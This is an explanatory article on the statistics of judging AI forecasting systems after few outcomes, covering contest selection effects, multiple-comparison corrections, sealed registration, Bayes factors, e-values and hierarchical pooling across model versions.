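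Suppose that 100 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. A careful forecaster gives each one 5%, while a reckless one gives 90% to ten chosen at random and 5% to the rest. The reckless forecaster has a 40% chance of making at least one spectacular correct call, while the careful one cannot make any. Yet the reckless forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.120, compared with 0.048 for the careful one (lower is better).

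An AI that gave 90% to a surprising event that then happened may have been reckless and lucky, or it may have had better information than other forecasters. The difference would show in how often its other 90% forecasts came true, but news reports about the successful call usually leave those forecasts out.

### The Metaculus Cup

The best-known contest between AI systems and people is the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus holds several times a year with about 50 or 60 questions a season. The best AI's place rose steadily from eighth in summer 2025 to first in summer 2026. The table shows the three seasons before the first AI victory. Regular forecasters are those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

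| Season | Best AI | All entrants | Regular forecasters | Metaculus's own bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic, 8th | about 550 | 51 | 37th |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic, 4th | 539 | 42 | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen, 3rd | 1,130 | 54 | 33rd |

Mantic's summer result comes from TIME, Preseen's from Alexander, and the number of regular forecasters from *AI Forecasting in 2026*. On its website, Mantic advertises its autumn place as fourth out of 539 people, or the top 1%. But most entrants answered few questions and had little chance of a high total. Metaculus's bot ranked 23rd among all entrants and also 23rd among regular forecasters, so everyone above it was a regular. Mantic was therefore fourth of the 42 regulars, in the top 10%. This is still a good result, but a forecaster of average skill among the regulars would do as well about one season in ten.

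AI systems took first and second place in a contest in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). While the contest was under way, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win.

The rise from eighth to first could come from a growing number of AI entrants, even if no system got better. If 50 regular forecasters are equally skilled and n of them are AIs, the expected place of the best AI is 51/(n + 1). That is between eighth and ninth with 5 AIs, about fourth with 12, third with 16 and about second with 25. Readers therefore need to know how many of the regular forecasters are AIs to interpret a high place, and the announcements don't include that number.

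More AI entries probably don't fully explain the AIs' better results. The comparison between teams of bots and professionals also shows a large improvement between 2025 and 2026, and it does not depend on one lucky entry. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AIs held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. If only 10 of 50 equally skilled regulars were AIs, the chance of at least five AIs in the top ten would be about 2%. If half of the regulars were AIs, the expected number would be five. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, himself compares such results to exhibition matches.

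The best AI systems looked weaker in the bots' tournament that summer. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals scored higher than all 274 bots. The bots had 27 times as many entries, and therefore far more chances to produce a lucky winner, so it is hard to dismiss this result as selection in the professionals' favour. An AI could win the Cup while professionals led the tournament because the two had different entrants and questions.

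A single high finish might be the best of many attempts, but in principle a system should not keep finishing near the top unless it is good. If a season has 50 equally skilled regular forecasters, a given system has a 20% chance of reaching the top ten and a 1 in 625 chance of doing so four seasons running. Even if twenty AI systems entered all four seasons, the chance that at least one would reach the top ten every time is only 3%.

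Mantic comes close to this standard. It was eighth and fourth in 2025, in the top ten again in spring 2026, and fifth in the unfinished summer standings that de Neufville shows. Selection is therefore a poor explanation for Mantic's record, and its system is very probably better than the average regular forecaster, though not necessarily the best. A system with an even chance of reaching the top ten each season would do so four times running 6% of the time, so there would be about an even chance that at least one of a dozen such systems would manage it. The reply also depends on the name referring to the same system each time, and developers often replace the underlying model between seasons.

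Other high places have not lasted as well. Preseen came third in spring, but its bot Preseen-Chestnut was 40th in the interim summer standings that Alexander quotes. By his count, two people and two AIs from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. If there were 50 equally skilled regulars, one would expect two repeats on average, and four or more about 10% of the time. Four repeats are some evidence of lasting skill, but the other six spring leaders had dropped out of the top ten.

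### Correcting for the number of contenders

The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence when more systems compete. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with twenty systems the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.25%. The five-question record, at 6.8%, is far too high to pass. If the market gave the AI a 55% chance of winning each further question, the AI would have to win the next six, making eleven in a row, to meet the threshold.

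This correction guards against false discoveries but makes real ones easier to miss. The number of questions needed to compensate grows slowly as the number of systems increases. On the assumptions used earlier, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions for one system named in advance, 750 for each of twenty systems and 1,200 for each of 527. The correction also requires the true number of systems, including any that their makers never mentioned.

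*The Copier Line* applies a less strict correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, to ForecastBench, limiting the expected share of false results among those declared significant to 5%. Two of the 527 entries score significantly better than the market price they were shown before the correction is applied, but neither does afterward: the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) and Cassi's system (p = 0.004). About 90 entries are close enough to the market that they might have no real advantage or disadvantage, and chance alone would make about two of these score significantly better than the market.

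According to the post, these two results need no correction because others had named both forecasters three weeks before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters' result, since ForecastBench had chosen them as its human comparison from the start, but weaker for Cassi's. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system in July because it had already ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and the August analysis reused the outcomes behind that ranking. Only questions that resolved after July could provide a new test. If 90 independent entries had no edge, there would be a 30% chance that at least one had a p-value as low as Cassi's.

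A p-value does not measure how good the winner is. *Inference on Winners* (Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for whatever came out best in a comparison. Because the winner's score had to be higher than the runner-up's, the method compares the observed score only with other scores that would also have won.

Suppose the best of twenty independent systems has a measured edge of 0.025 over the market, the second best has 0.020, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.010. A conventional 95% interval for the winner runs from 0.005 to 0.045, entirely above zero, but it doesn't account for the fact that a system had to score above 0.020 to win. The corrected estimate is 0.014, the true edge at which a winning score would be equally likely to fall above or below 0.025. The corrected interval runs from −0.050 to 0.043, so the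 winner may have no edge.

The correction depends heavily on the runner-up. If the second-best system had an edge of 0, the winner would have finished first even with much worse luck, and the corrected estimate would be almost exactly 0.025. A narrow victory is therefore much weaker evidence than a clear one with the same score. Because the corrected intervals can be very wide after a narrow victory, Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that gives shorter ones, at the price of a guarantee that holds on average over possible winners and not for each winner separately. (Another approach is to pull the winner's score towards the average of comparable forecasters.)

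A fresh test is simpler and more convincing than either correction. Once the winner has been identified, its forecasts on new questions need no adjustment for the contenders it beat, because past luck doesn't affect future outcomes. If the system with the five-question record won on five more questions like the first five, the second result would favour its claim by the full 2.5 to 1. The current Metaculus Cup season, which Metaculus says runs until 1 January 2027, is such a test for the summer's leading systems.

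Held-out questions, which developers keep out of an agent's training, are a fair test only if nobody uses them to choose between systems. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that a new forecasting agent was about as accurate as a version of Claude Fable 5.2 on 200 held-out questions. Holding the questions out prevents the agent from learning the answers, but if a developer tries ten agents on the same questions and publishes the best result, that result still has to be corrected for having been picked from ten.

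### Registration and sealed forecasts

Many of these problems would be smaller if the makers of AI forecasters had to announce in advance which system they were testing, on which questions, over what period and by what measure. Readers could then ignore any favourable measure added later and count the failures. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does part of this for political questions. It publishes forecasts by Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and tracks which questions have since resolved or changed.

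Sealing forecasts until the deadline prevents rivals from copying them, as they could if the forecasts were public. In Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's test, an AI computes a short code from its forecasts and a secret random number. Before the deadline, it publishes the code on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Nobody can work out the forecasts from the code. After the deadline, the AI reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and a program checks that they produce the same code. If the AI had changed even one probability, the codes would not match.

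This is strong protection against backdating, quiet revision and copying. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also write that nobody can selectively report a record kept this way. That seems right for a single account, since anyone can see its whole history, including codes whose forecasts the owner never revealed. A contest should score these as failures, because otherwise an owner could reveal only the forecasts that turned out well. But anyone can open many accounts in Foresight Arena. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, so someone who seals a different set under each of 32 accounts is certain to end up with one perfect, properly timestamped record, and never has to mention the other 31. An owner can also abandon an account after a bad start and open another.

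Limiting each developer to one entry, with proof of who owns it, would prevent this. Developers could still test versions privately before choosing which to enter, but those tests would no longer inflate the registered record. A newspaper could also still cover only the winner among a hundred honest entrants, though an official could check the register to see how many had entered.

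## Updating a belief about a forecaster after a few outcomes

A public register can show that a record is complete, but an official still has to decide how much five outcomes should change their opinion of the forecaster. Anyone who can say what they believed beforehand can use Bayes' rule to work this out.

### The Bayes factor between two forecasters

Suppose that either the AI's five probabilities are right or the market's are. An official who thinks these equally likely gives the AI odds of 1 to 1, and one who gives the AI a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

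odds after the outcomes = odds before × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the observed outcomes under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The AI gave the five outcomes a joint probability of 0.171 and the market gave them 0.068, so the factor is 2.5 in the AI's favour. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2.5 to 9, a probability of 22%. The table shows the two officials' beliefs after each question.

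| Question | Factor | Product so far | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins the legislature | 0.90/0.80 = 1.13 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| Incumbent loses | 0.70/0.55 = 1.27 | 1.43 | 59% | 14% |
| No ceasefire | 0.70/0.55 = 1.27 | 1.82 | 65% | 17% |
| No coup | 0.97/0.94 = 1.03 | 1.88 | 65% | 17% |
| Referendum fails | 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 | 2.51 | 71% | 22% |

The AI did better than the market on every question, so 2.5 is the largest factor these forecasts could have produced. If all five outcomes had gone the other way, the factor would have been about 10 in the market's favour. Even if the AI's probabilities are exactly right, five questions like these typically multiply the odds by only about 1.18, and it would take about 90 questions to reach a factor of 20.

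Dawid and Musio (2014) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* that the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores. The AI led by 0.184 per question, or 0.92 over five questions, so the Bayes factor in its favor is e^0.92, or about 2.5. Readers can therefore calculate the Bayes factor between any two forecasters from their published total log scores on the same independent questions.

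The p-value of 6.8% makes the same record look more impressive because it is only the denominator of the Bayes factor, the market's probability for the five outcomes. It leaves out the numerator, the probability that the AI's own forecasts gave those outcomes, which was just 17%. An official who started at 1 to 1 odds should still think there is a 29% chance that the market was right.

These percentages also assume that either the AI or the market is exactly right. Suppose the official adds a third possibility, that the true probability is halfway between the AI's and the market's on every question, and gives each of the three a one-third chance. The halfway probabilities give the outcomes a joint probability of 0.111. The updated chances of being right are then 49% for the AI, 32% for the halfway view and 19% for the market. The AI is still about 2.5 times as likely as the market to be right,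 but its own chance is now below 50%.

The factor is still useful if nobody is exactly right. The statistician Philip Dawid developed the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") approach, which judges a forecaster by comparing each forecast with the next outcome. He presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984). In his lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, he notes that the difference in log scores measures two forecasters' relative performance without assuming that either one's model is true.

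Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, add the principle that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it actually issued and the outcomes, whatever strategy produced those forecasts. This suits language models, since nobody can write down every forecast a model would have made if events had gone differently. But the forecaster must not see the outcome first. A model whose training data covered the referendum's outcome could get a huge Bayes factor for a hindcast without any skill.

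A short record can reveal little about which forecaster is more accurate. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* lists several sets of probabilities for the seven games of baseball's 2019 World Series, each made before the game. The joint probability of the seven results was 0.0041 under the betting odds and 0.0037 under FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, a factor of 1.09 in favour of the betting odds. An imaginary fan of the Washington Nationals, who gave the team at least 60% in every game, beat the betting odds by a factor of 1.2 because the Nationals won four of the seven. A forecast of 50% for every game beat the betting odds by a factor of 1.9. Over 25,165 games from 2010 to 2019, the betting odds were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight on average, but nobody could have established that from one World Series.

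### When the factors cannot be multiplied

For the 2026 midterms, the Bayes factor is 1.17 for FiftyPlusOne over Decision Desk HQ on the House and 1.64 for Silver Bulletin over *The Economist* on the Senate. These factors compare different pairs of forecasters, so multiplying them is meaningless. By Morris's figures, Silver Bulletin's factor over *The Economist* on the House was about 1.04. Multiplying that by their Senate factor of 1.64 gives about 1.7.

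Even 1.70 is too high, because the two results depended on each other. The joint probability of both wins is the probability of a Democratic House times the probability of a Democratic Senate given a Democratic House. If Democrats could win the Senate only if they also won the House, which seems close to the truth in 2026, a House win raises the chance of a Senate win from 82% to 85% on Silver Bulletin's numbers and from 50% to 54% on *The Economist*'s. The Senate result then adds a factor of 1.58, and the correct total is 1.04 × 1.58, or 1.64, the same as for the Senate alone.

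The mistake is small here because everyone expected the House result, but it can be much larger in close races. If an AI gives one party 60% in each of ten races, the market gives it 50%, and the party wins all ten, multiplying the factors gives 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2. If one national swing decided all ten races together, the correct factor is 1.2.

Multiplying each forecaster's probabilities across questions is valid, even if the outcomes depend strongly on one another, when both forecasters state each probability after seeing the earlier outcomes. The World Series forecasts were made this way. If all the forecasts were made on the same morning, multiplying them is valid only if the outcomes are independent. Otherwise, the comparison requires the forecasters' joint probabilities.

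### Counting correct calls

Companies often report only the number of correct calls, such as five out of five, without the AI's probabilities. The simplest model assumes that the AI has the same unknown chance of being right on every question, called its hit rate. A Beta(a, b) distribution describes a belief about this rate. Its mean is a/(a + b), and after h hits and m misses it becomes Beta(a + h, b + m), so a and b work like hits and misses the reader has already seen.

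Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every hit rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After five hits and no misses, it becomes Beta(6, 1), with a mean of 6/7, or about 0.86. The chance that the true rate is below x is then x⁶, which equals 5% when x is about 0.61, so a reader who started with this prior should be 95% sure that the hit rate is above 0.61.

A reader who has seen similar systems get about two-thirds of such questions right might start from a Beta(20, 10) prior, which has a mean of 0.67. Five correct forecasts in a row raise the mean only to 25/35, or 0.71, because the new outcomes carry 5/35 of the weight. The 5th percentile moves from about 0.52 to 0.58.

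The usual error bars perform badly on samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise AI evaluations that rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a normal distribution. The standard 95% interval based on it is

hit rate ± 1.96 × √(hit rate × (1 − hit rate) / n).

For five hits out of five, the normal-approximation interval has zero width, as though the AI could never be wrong. For four out of five, the score of both the AI and the market in the five-question record, it runs from 0.45 to an impossible 1.15. A Bayesian interval with a flat prior runs from 0.36 to 0.96. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues also recommend, gives almost the same range, 0.38 to 0.96.

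To test the methods, the researchers simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known hit rates. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size. The main simulations drew the true hit rates from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which gave it an advantage. But when the researchers used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than the normal intervals'.

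Bowyer and colleagues also model questions that come in clusters, such as several races in one election. They give each cluster its own hit rate, which varies around the forecaster's overall rate. Suppose the five correct calls all came from one election, and hits within an election have a correlation of 0.5. With a flat prior, the mean for the overall hit rate then falls from 0.86 to 0.74, and the lower limit falls from 0.61 to 0.33.

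Like any method based on hit rates, this model cannot distinguish the AI from the market in the five-question record, so it is a fallback for when nobody has published the probabilities.

### Estimating miscalibration

A common model of miscalibration works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and assumes that

log-odds of the true probability = intercept + slope × log-odds of the forecast.

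A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the forecaster gives every event too high a probability. A slope below 1 means its probabilities are too extreme. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a forecast of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 75%, and the AI's 3% forecast for a coup corresponds to 15%.

Five outcomes provide little information about the slope. With the intercept at 0, the probability of the five results is 0.171 if the slope is 1 (good calibration), 0.105 if it is 0.5 (severe overconfidence) and 0.217 if it is 2 (far too much caution). The results therefore favour good calibration over severe overconfidence by only 1.6 to 1, and they slightly favour far too much caution over good calibration.

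Suppose an official's prior for the slope is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.30. After the five outcomes, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.29. The official's 95% range for the true risk when the forecast is 3% narrows from 0.4%–19% to 0.4%–15%. An embassy that would evacuate its staff at 10% still can't rule out that the true risk is above its threshold.

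The intercept is just as hard to estimate. The AI's probabilities add up to 2.53 expected events, and two happened. With a normal prior on the intercept (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5), the estimate moves to about −0.11, which would lower a 60% forecast to 57%.

Without a prior, the official would need about 440 questions with a similar mix of forecasts to reduce the standard error of the slope to 0.1, even if the intercept were known. Extreme forecasts are especially informative about the slope. The coup question provides nearly a third of the expected information from the five questions, mostly because a coup would have been strong evidence of overconfidence. The official learns much less when there is no coup, which is the usual outcome.

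### Choosing the prior

A prior can be based on how often similar claims have held up, what is known about the AI's procedure, or the quality of the benchmark, since a market with few traders is easier to beat than a busy one. On ForecastBench, none of the 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they were shown, which suggests that prior odds of 1 to 9 may be too high for an unknown system. The AI's maker benefits from a high prior and its rivals from a low one, so neither should choose it. Officials should write down their prior before they see the record, because afterwards they could easily pick one that gives the answer they want.

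Judging a forecaster from a few outcomes requires a prior, though some people would rather do without one. In Daigle's example, someone correctly guesses five coin tosses in a row, which happens by luck about 3% of the time. This result is 32 times as probable if the person can predict coin tosses perfectly as if they are guessing. If one person in 10,000 can do this, the chance that this person can is still only 0.3%, though Daigle says you would probably believe it. Five correct calls on close elections would likewise be 32 times as probable from an AI that predicts them perfectly as from a coin, but most people would rightly find the AI's skill more believable, because elections are more predictable than coin tosses.

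A more serious objection is that with so little data, the answer depends mostly on the prior. The table shows the probability that the AI is right and the market wrong after updating by the factor of 2.5 from the five-question record, and after updating by a factor of 20 from a much longer record.

| Before | After a factor of 2.5 | After a factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 51% |
| 10% | 22% | 69% |
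| 25% | 46% | 87% |
| 50% | 71% | 95% |
| 75% | 88% | 98% |

After five questions, an official who started out 5% sure of the AI and one who started out 75% sure still disagree almost completely. The usual response is to publish the Bayes factor along with results for a range of priors, so that readers can see how much the prior matters and apply their own. Working backwards also shows that an official who is 90% sure of the AI after this record must have been 78% sure before it.

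This reply shows how the conclusion depends on the prior but doesn't reduce that dependence, and the official still has to act on some prior. Ignoring priors doesn't avoid the problem. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) notes that choosing whichever forecaster has the better log score is the same as starting from odds of 1 to 1 and treating both possible mistakes as equally bad. An official who started at odds of 1 to 9 for the AI would need a Bayes factor above 9 before preferring it.

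The Bayes factor can also depend on a prior if a hypothesis contains an unknown quantity. Dawid and Musio call the factor "objective" only in the sense that it leaves out the prior odds between the hypotheses. Suppose an AI gets five calls out of five right, and we compare "the AI has some unknown hit rate" with "the AI is tossing a coin". The factor is 5.3 if the unknown rate has a flat prior, 4.9 if it has the Beta(20, 10) prior, and 10.5 if every rate between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely. The factor of 2.5 needs no such prior because the AI and the market each stated definite probabilities. This is another reason to ask forecasters for probabilities instead of calls.

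### Tests that allow repeated checking

Repeatedly checking a p-value can more than double the rate of false positives. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) simulated a t-test at the 5% level on 600 forecasts, with three chances to stop early. The test wrongly showed one forecaster to be better 12% of the time.

A bet against the market shows how to avoid this. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and, before each question, splits all their money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to the AI's probabilities, buying at the market's prices. On the legislature question, the gambler spends 90p on "yes", which costs 80p per £1 of payout, and so has £1.13 when the party wins. After five questions, the gambler has £2.51, which equals the Bayes factor. Dawid and Vovk use this kind of game to judge forecasters in general.

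If the market's prices were fair, the gambler's expected wealth would stay at £1, as with the Kalshi account. The chance of the gambler ever reaching £20 would then be at most 1 in 20, however many questions there are and however often anyone checks. An observer can stop as soon as the gambler has £20 and reject the market's prices at the 5% level. The gambler's wealth is an e-value, a quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a cautious p-value, which is 0.40 for the five-question record. On a scale that Henzi and Ziegel quote, any e-value between 1 and 3.16 is "poor" evidence.

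This bet tests only the market's prices. To test whether the market is at least as accurate as the AI by Brier score, Henzi and Ziegel replace the market's price with the midpoint between the two forecasts. The e-value for the five questions then falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If the AI's probabilities are right, the e-value would typically take about 340 similar questions to reach 20, compared with about 90 in the test of the prices.

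The method is valid even if the world changes or the questions differ, but the forecasts and the bet must be fixed before each outcome, and nobody may drop a losing record. If twenty AIs compete, the average of their e-values is still valid, but the highest one is not. If each starts with £1, and one ends with £20 while the other nineteen lose everything, the average is £1, which is no evidence against the market.

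If an AI makes a new forecast before earlier questions have resolved, multiplying the e-values is not always valid. Henzi and Ziegel instead split the forecasts into sequences without overlaps, multiply the e-values within each sequence and average the products, which makes the test less likely to detect real skill. Even without overlaps, the test is less likely to detect skill than a conventional test whose sample size was fixed in advance.

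Their test also takes as its null hypothesis that the market is at least as good as the AI on every question, so rejecting it shows only that the AI is sometimes better. The confidence sequences in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* estimate the average difference in performance, which is usually what an official wants to know. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses e-values to test calibration.

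On five questions, a confidence sequence gives a very wide interval. The simplest version uses only the fact that two Brier scores can't differ by more than 1. Its interval extends at least 1.2 on either side of the AI's measured edge of 0.078, so it rules out no possible difference between the AI and the market. Accounting for how close their forecasts were narrows the interval to about 0.14 on either side at best, so the market could still be the better forecaster.

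## Pooling evidence across questions, subjects and model versions

An official can base a prior for a new AI forecaster on the records of similar ones. If most AI forecasters have been about as accurate as the market, a new one with a large edge over the market in its record has probably been lucky, and the other records help the official estimate how lucky.

With no pooling, the official ignores the other records and takes the AI's edge of 0.078 on the five questions at face value. With complete pooling, the official assumes all comparable systems are equally good and gives each the group's average edge. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the AI's own record as it gets longer.

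In the classic example, from *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, Efron and Morris (1977) used 18 baseball players' batting averages (hits divided by at-bats) after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They moved each player's average about four-fifths of the way towards the group's average of 0.265, so Roberto Clemente's 0.400 became 0.294. This cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds. Clemente went on to hit 0.346, about halfway between the two figures. The method didn't take into account that he had already won four batting titles.

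### The weight on a forecaster's own record

Suppose that the true edges of comparable systems have mean m and standard deviation t. The AI's measured edge x differs from its true edge by luck, which has variance s²/n, where s² is the variance of the edge on one question and n is the number of questions. The pooled estimate is m + w(x − m), where w is the weight on the AI's own record. Its error consists of a fraction w of the luck and a fraction 1 − w of the AI's true difference from the average. If these are independent, the expected squared error is

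w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n).

For the five-question record, s²/n is 0.0024 if the market's prices are right. If comparable systems have an average edge of zero and t is 0.02, the weight is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0024), or 0.14, and the estimated edge shrinks from 0.078 to 0.011. If true edges follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for this AI's edge is −0.025 to 0.047, and the chance that it is better than the market is 73%. The AI's own record would get half the weight after about 30 such questions.

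The result depends heavily on t.

| Spread of true edges (t) | Weight on the AI's own record | Estimated edge | Questions needed for half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 480 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 120 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.011 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.040 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.063 | 1 |

Published scores give a rough estimate of t. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, six language models without search tools had Brier scores from 0.183 to 0.234 on questions that resolved after June 2025. The standard deviation of those scores is 0.02, but it is only 0.004 among the four Claude models. Using 0.004 for t would give a five-question record less than 1% of the weight. The right value of t therefore depends on whether the comparison group is mixed or made up of closely related models.

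In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in seven models' Brier scores on 40 questions to differences between questions, and only 0.5% to differences between models. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the models' 0.5% share implies a t of about 0.014. On another set of questions, about event counts in the conflict database ACLED, the models' share was 7.5%, which implies a t of about 0.055 by the same calculation. Seven models are too few to estimate either share well.

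The estimate depends just as much on the assumed average. Most forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, so an average edge of zero may be too high. If the average is −0.02, the estimate for the AI becomes −0.006, so the AI is probably worse than the market even though it beat the market on all five questions.

A normal distribution also makes exceptional systems very rare. Suppose instead that one system in twenty has a true edge of 0.10 and the rest are spread around zero as before. The five-question record then raises the chance that this AI is one of the exceptional systems from 5% to 13%, and its estimated edge is 0.023 instead of 0.011.

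### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

If enough systems have answered enough questions, evaluators can use a hierarchical model to estimate each system's skill together with the average and spread across systems. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analysing many data sets jointly gave smaller errors than averaging the results on each one separately.

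The UK AI Security Institute has released software for pooling results with a hierarchical model. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects, at about 66%. Similarly, if an AI forecaster had answered a thousand questions about sport and five about coups, its average score would almost entirely reflect its performance on sport.

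That example had thousands of answers, so the prior hardly mattered, but it would matter a great deal with only five. On the log-odds scale, the model's prior gives a 95% chance that the spread between subjects is below 0.2, but coding and reasoning were each about 0.9 from their midpoint. With a spread of 0.1 and only five coding answers, those answers would get about 1% of the weight in the estimate for coding.

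Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule fails on short records. An AI with four correct calls out of five has a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.96, which contains the interval of an AI with 60 correct calls out of 100. The rule would treat the two as equivalent, even though the first AI's true hit rate could be 0.9.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises HiBayES for not defining the mix of tasks a model will face in use, and for relying on non-informative priors. The first criticism matters to an official whose questions are mostly about coups. The second seems overstated, since Luettgau and colleagues recommend mildly informative priors. The paper's alternative is an imprecise prior, which replaces a single assumption with a range. For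 the five-question record, if t is between 0.01 and 0.05 and the average edge is between −0.02 and 0, the AI's estimated edge ranges from −0.016 to 0.040.

Evaluators can test whether pooling helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without partial pooling across five tasks, compared how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, and chose a pooled model on that basis.

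NIST, the US standards agency, also recommends models of this kind. Its *New Report*, from February 2026, separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The AI did better than the market on its five questions, but an official needs to know how well it will do on the next five. To estimate that, someone has to decide which questions count as similar.

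### Evidence from other subjects

An AI may have answered thousands of ordinary questions but only a few about elections. Suppose that the AI's true edges on the two kinds of question come from a joint normal distribution, each with a mean of zero and standard deviation t, and that the correlation between them is r. Even if unlimited ordinary questions revealed the ordinary edge exactly, the variance of the election edge would still be

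t²(1 − r²).

Ordinary questions can therefore reduce the uncertainty about election skill, measured as variance, by at most a fraction r². With r = 0.5, the maximum reduction is 25%, which lowers the standard deviation only from 0.020 to 0.017. With r = 0.9, the maximum is 81%, which lowers it to 0.009.

The best prediction of an AI's edge on election questions is r times its edge on ordinary questions. Suppose its ordinary edge is known to be 0.03. If r is 0.5, its predicted edge on elections is 0.015, and the chance that it beats the market there is about 81%. If r is 0.9, the predicted edge is 0.027 and the chance is over 99%. Adding the five-question record, if all five questions count as election questions, raises these predictions to 0.022 and 0.029. The record changes the prediction less when r is high because the ordinary edge already predicts the election edge closely.

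When r is low, each election question provides much more evidence than an ordinary one. With a t of 0.02 and questions like the five in the invented record, an unlimited number of ordinary questions provides as much evidence as about 10 independent election questions if r is 0.5, and about 127 if r is 0.9. The first 300 ordinary questions provide about 91% of the benefit of an unlimited number, so a developer who has already answered 300 would do better to look for more election questions than to answer another 3,000 ordinary ones.

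The value of r has to come from forecasters tested on both kinds of question, not from the formula. It may well be far below 1, since in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world, some models ranked well on yes-or-no questions but lower on questions about quantities.

### Evidence from earlier versions

Because developers often replace the underlying model, much of a long record may belong to a version that is no longer in use. How much the old record still matters depends on how much skill changes between versions. If the change has a mean of zero and standard deviation u, then as a guide to the new version, the old record has variance s²/n + u² instead of s²/n. This means that n old questions are worth

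n / (1 + nu²/s²)

questions answered by the new version.

With a u of 0.01 and questions like the five, 300 questions from before an upgrade are worth 85 new ones, and five are worth 4.8. No record from before the upgrade, however long, can be worth more than about 120 new questions. A long record loses a much larger share of its value than a short one, so a rule such as "count every old result as half" discounts short records too much and long ones too little. After two upgrades with independent changes, the 300 questions are worth 50 new ones.

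If new versions are usually better, the official should add the average improvement to the old version's edge. But some upgrades make no difference or make forecasts worse. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions, and Sonnet 4.6 did not differ significantly from Sonnet 4.5. These are old models tested without search tools, so the results may not apply to current forecasting systems.

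The change was much larger on geopolitics, where the Brier score rose from 0.102 for Opus 4.1 to 0.229 for Opus 4.6. But there were only 34 geopolitics questions, and the change was the largest among the nine subjects. Judging by the paper's interval for all questions, the difference between the two models' scores on a question had a standard deviation of about 0.16. If true changes vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.02, partial pooling reduces the estimated deterioration on geopolitics from 0.127 to about 0.05. Even that would make the older model's record on geopolitics a poor guide to the newer model.

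Further training can change a forecaster even if its developer keeps the same base model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 resolved questions, using a different proper scoring rule as the reward for each copy. On 965 new questions, the original model's Brier score was 0.186, and the trained copies scored between 0.165 and 0.173. The largest improvement, 0.021, is about equal to the spread assumed between whole systems.

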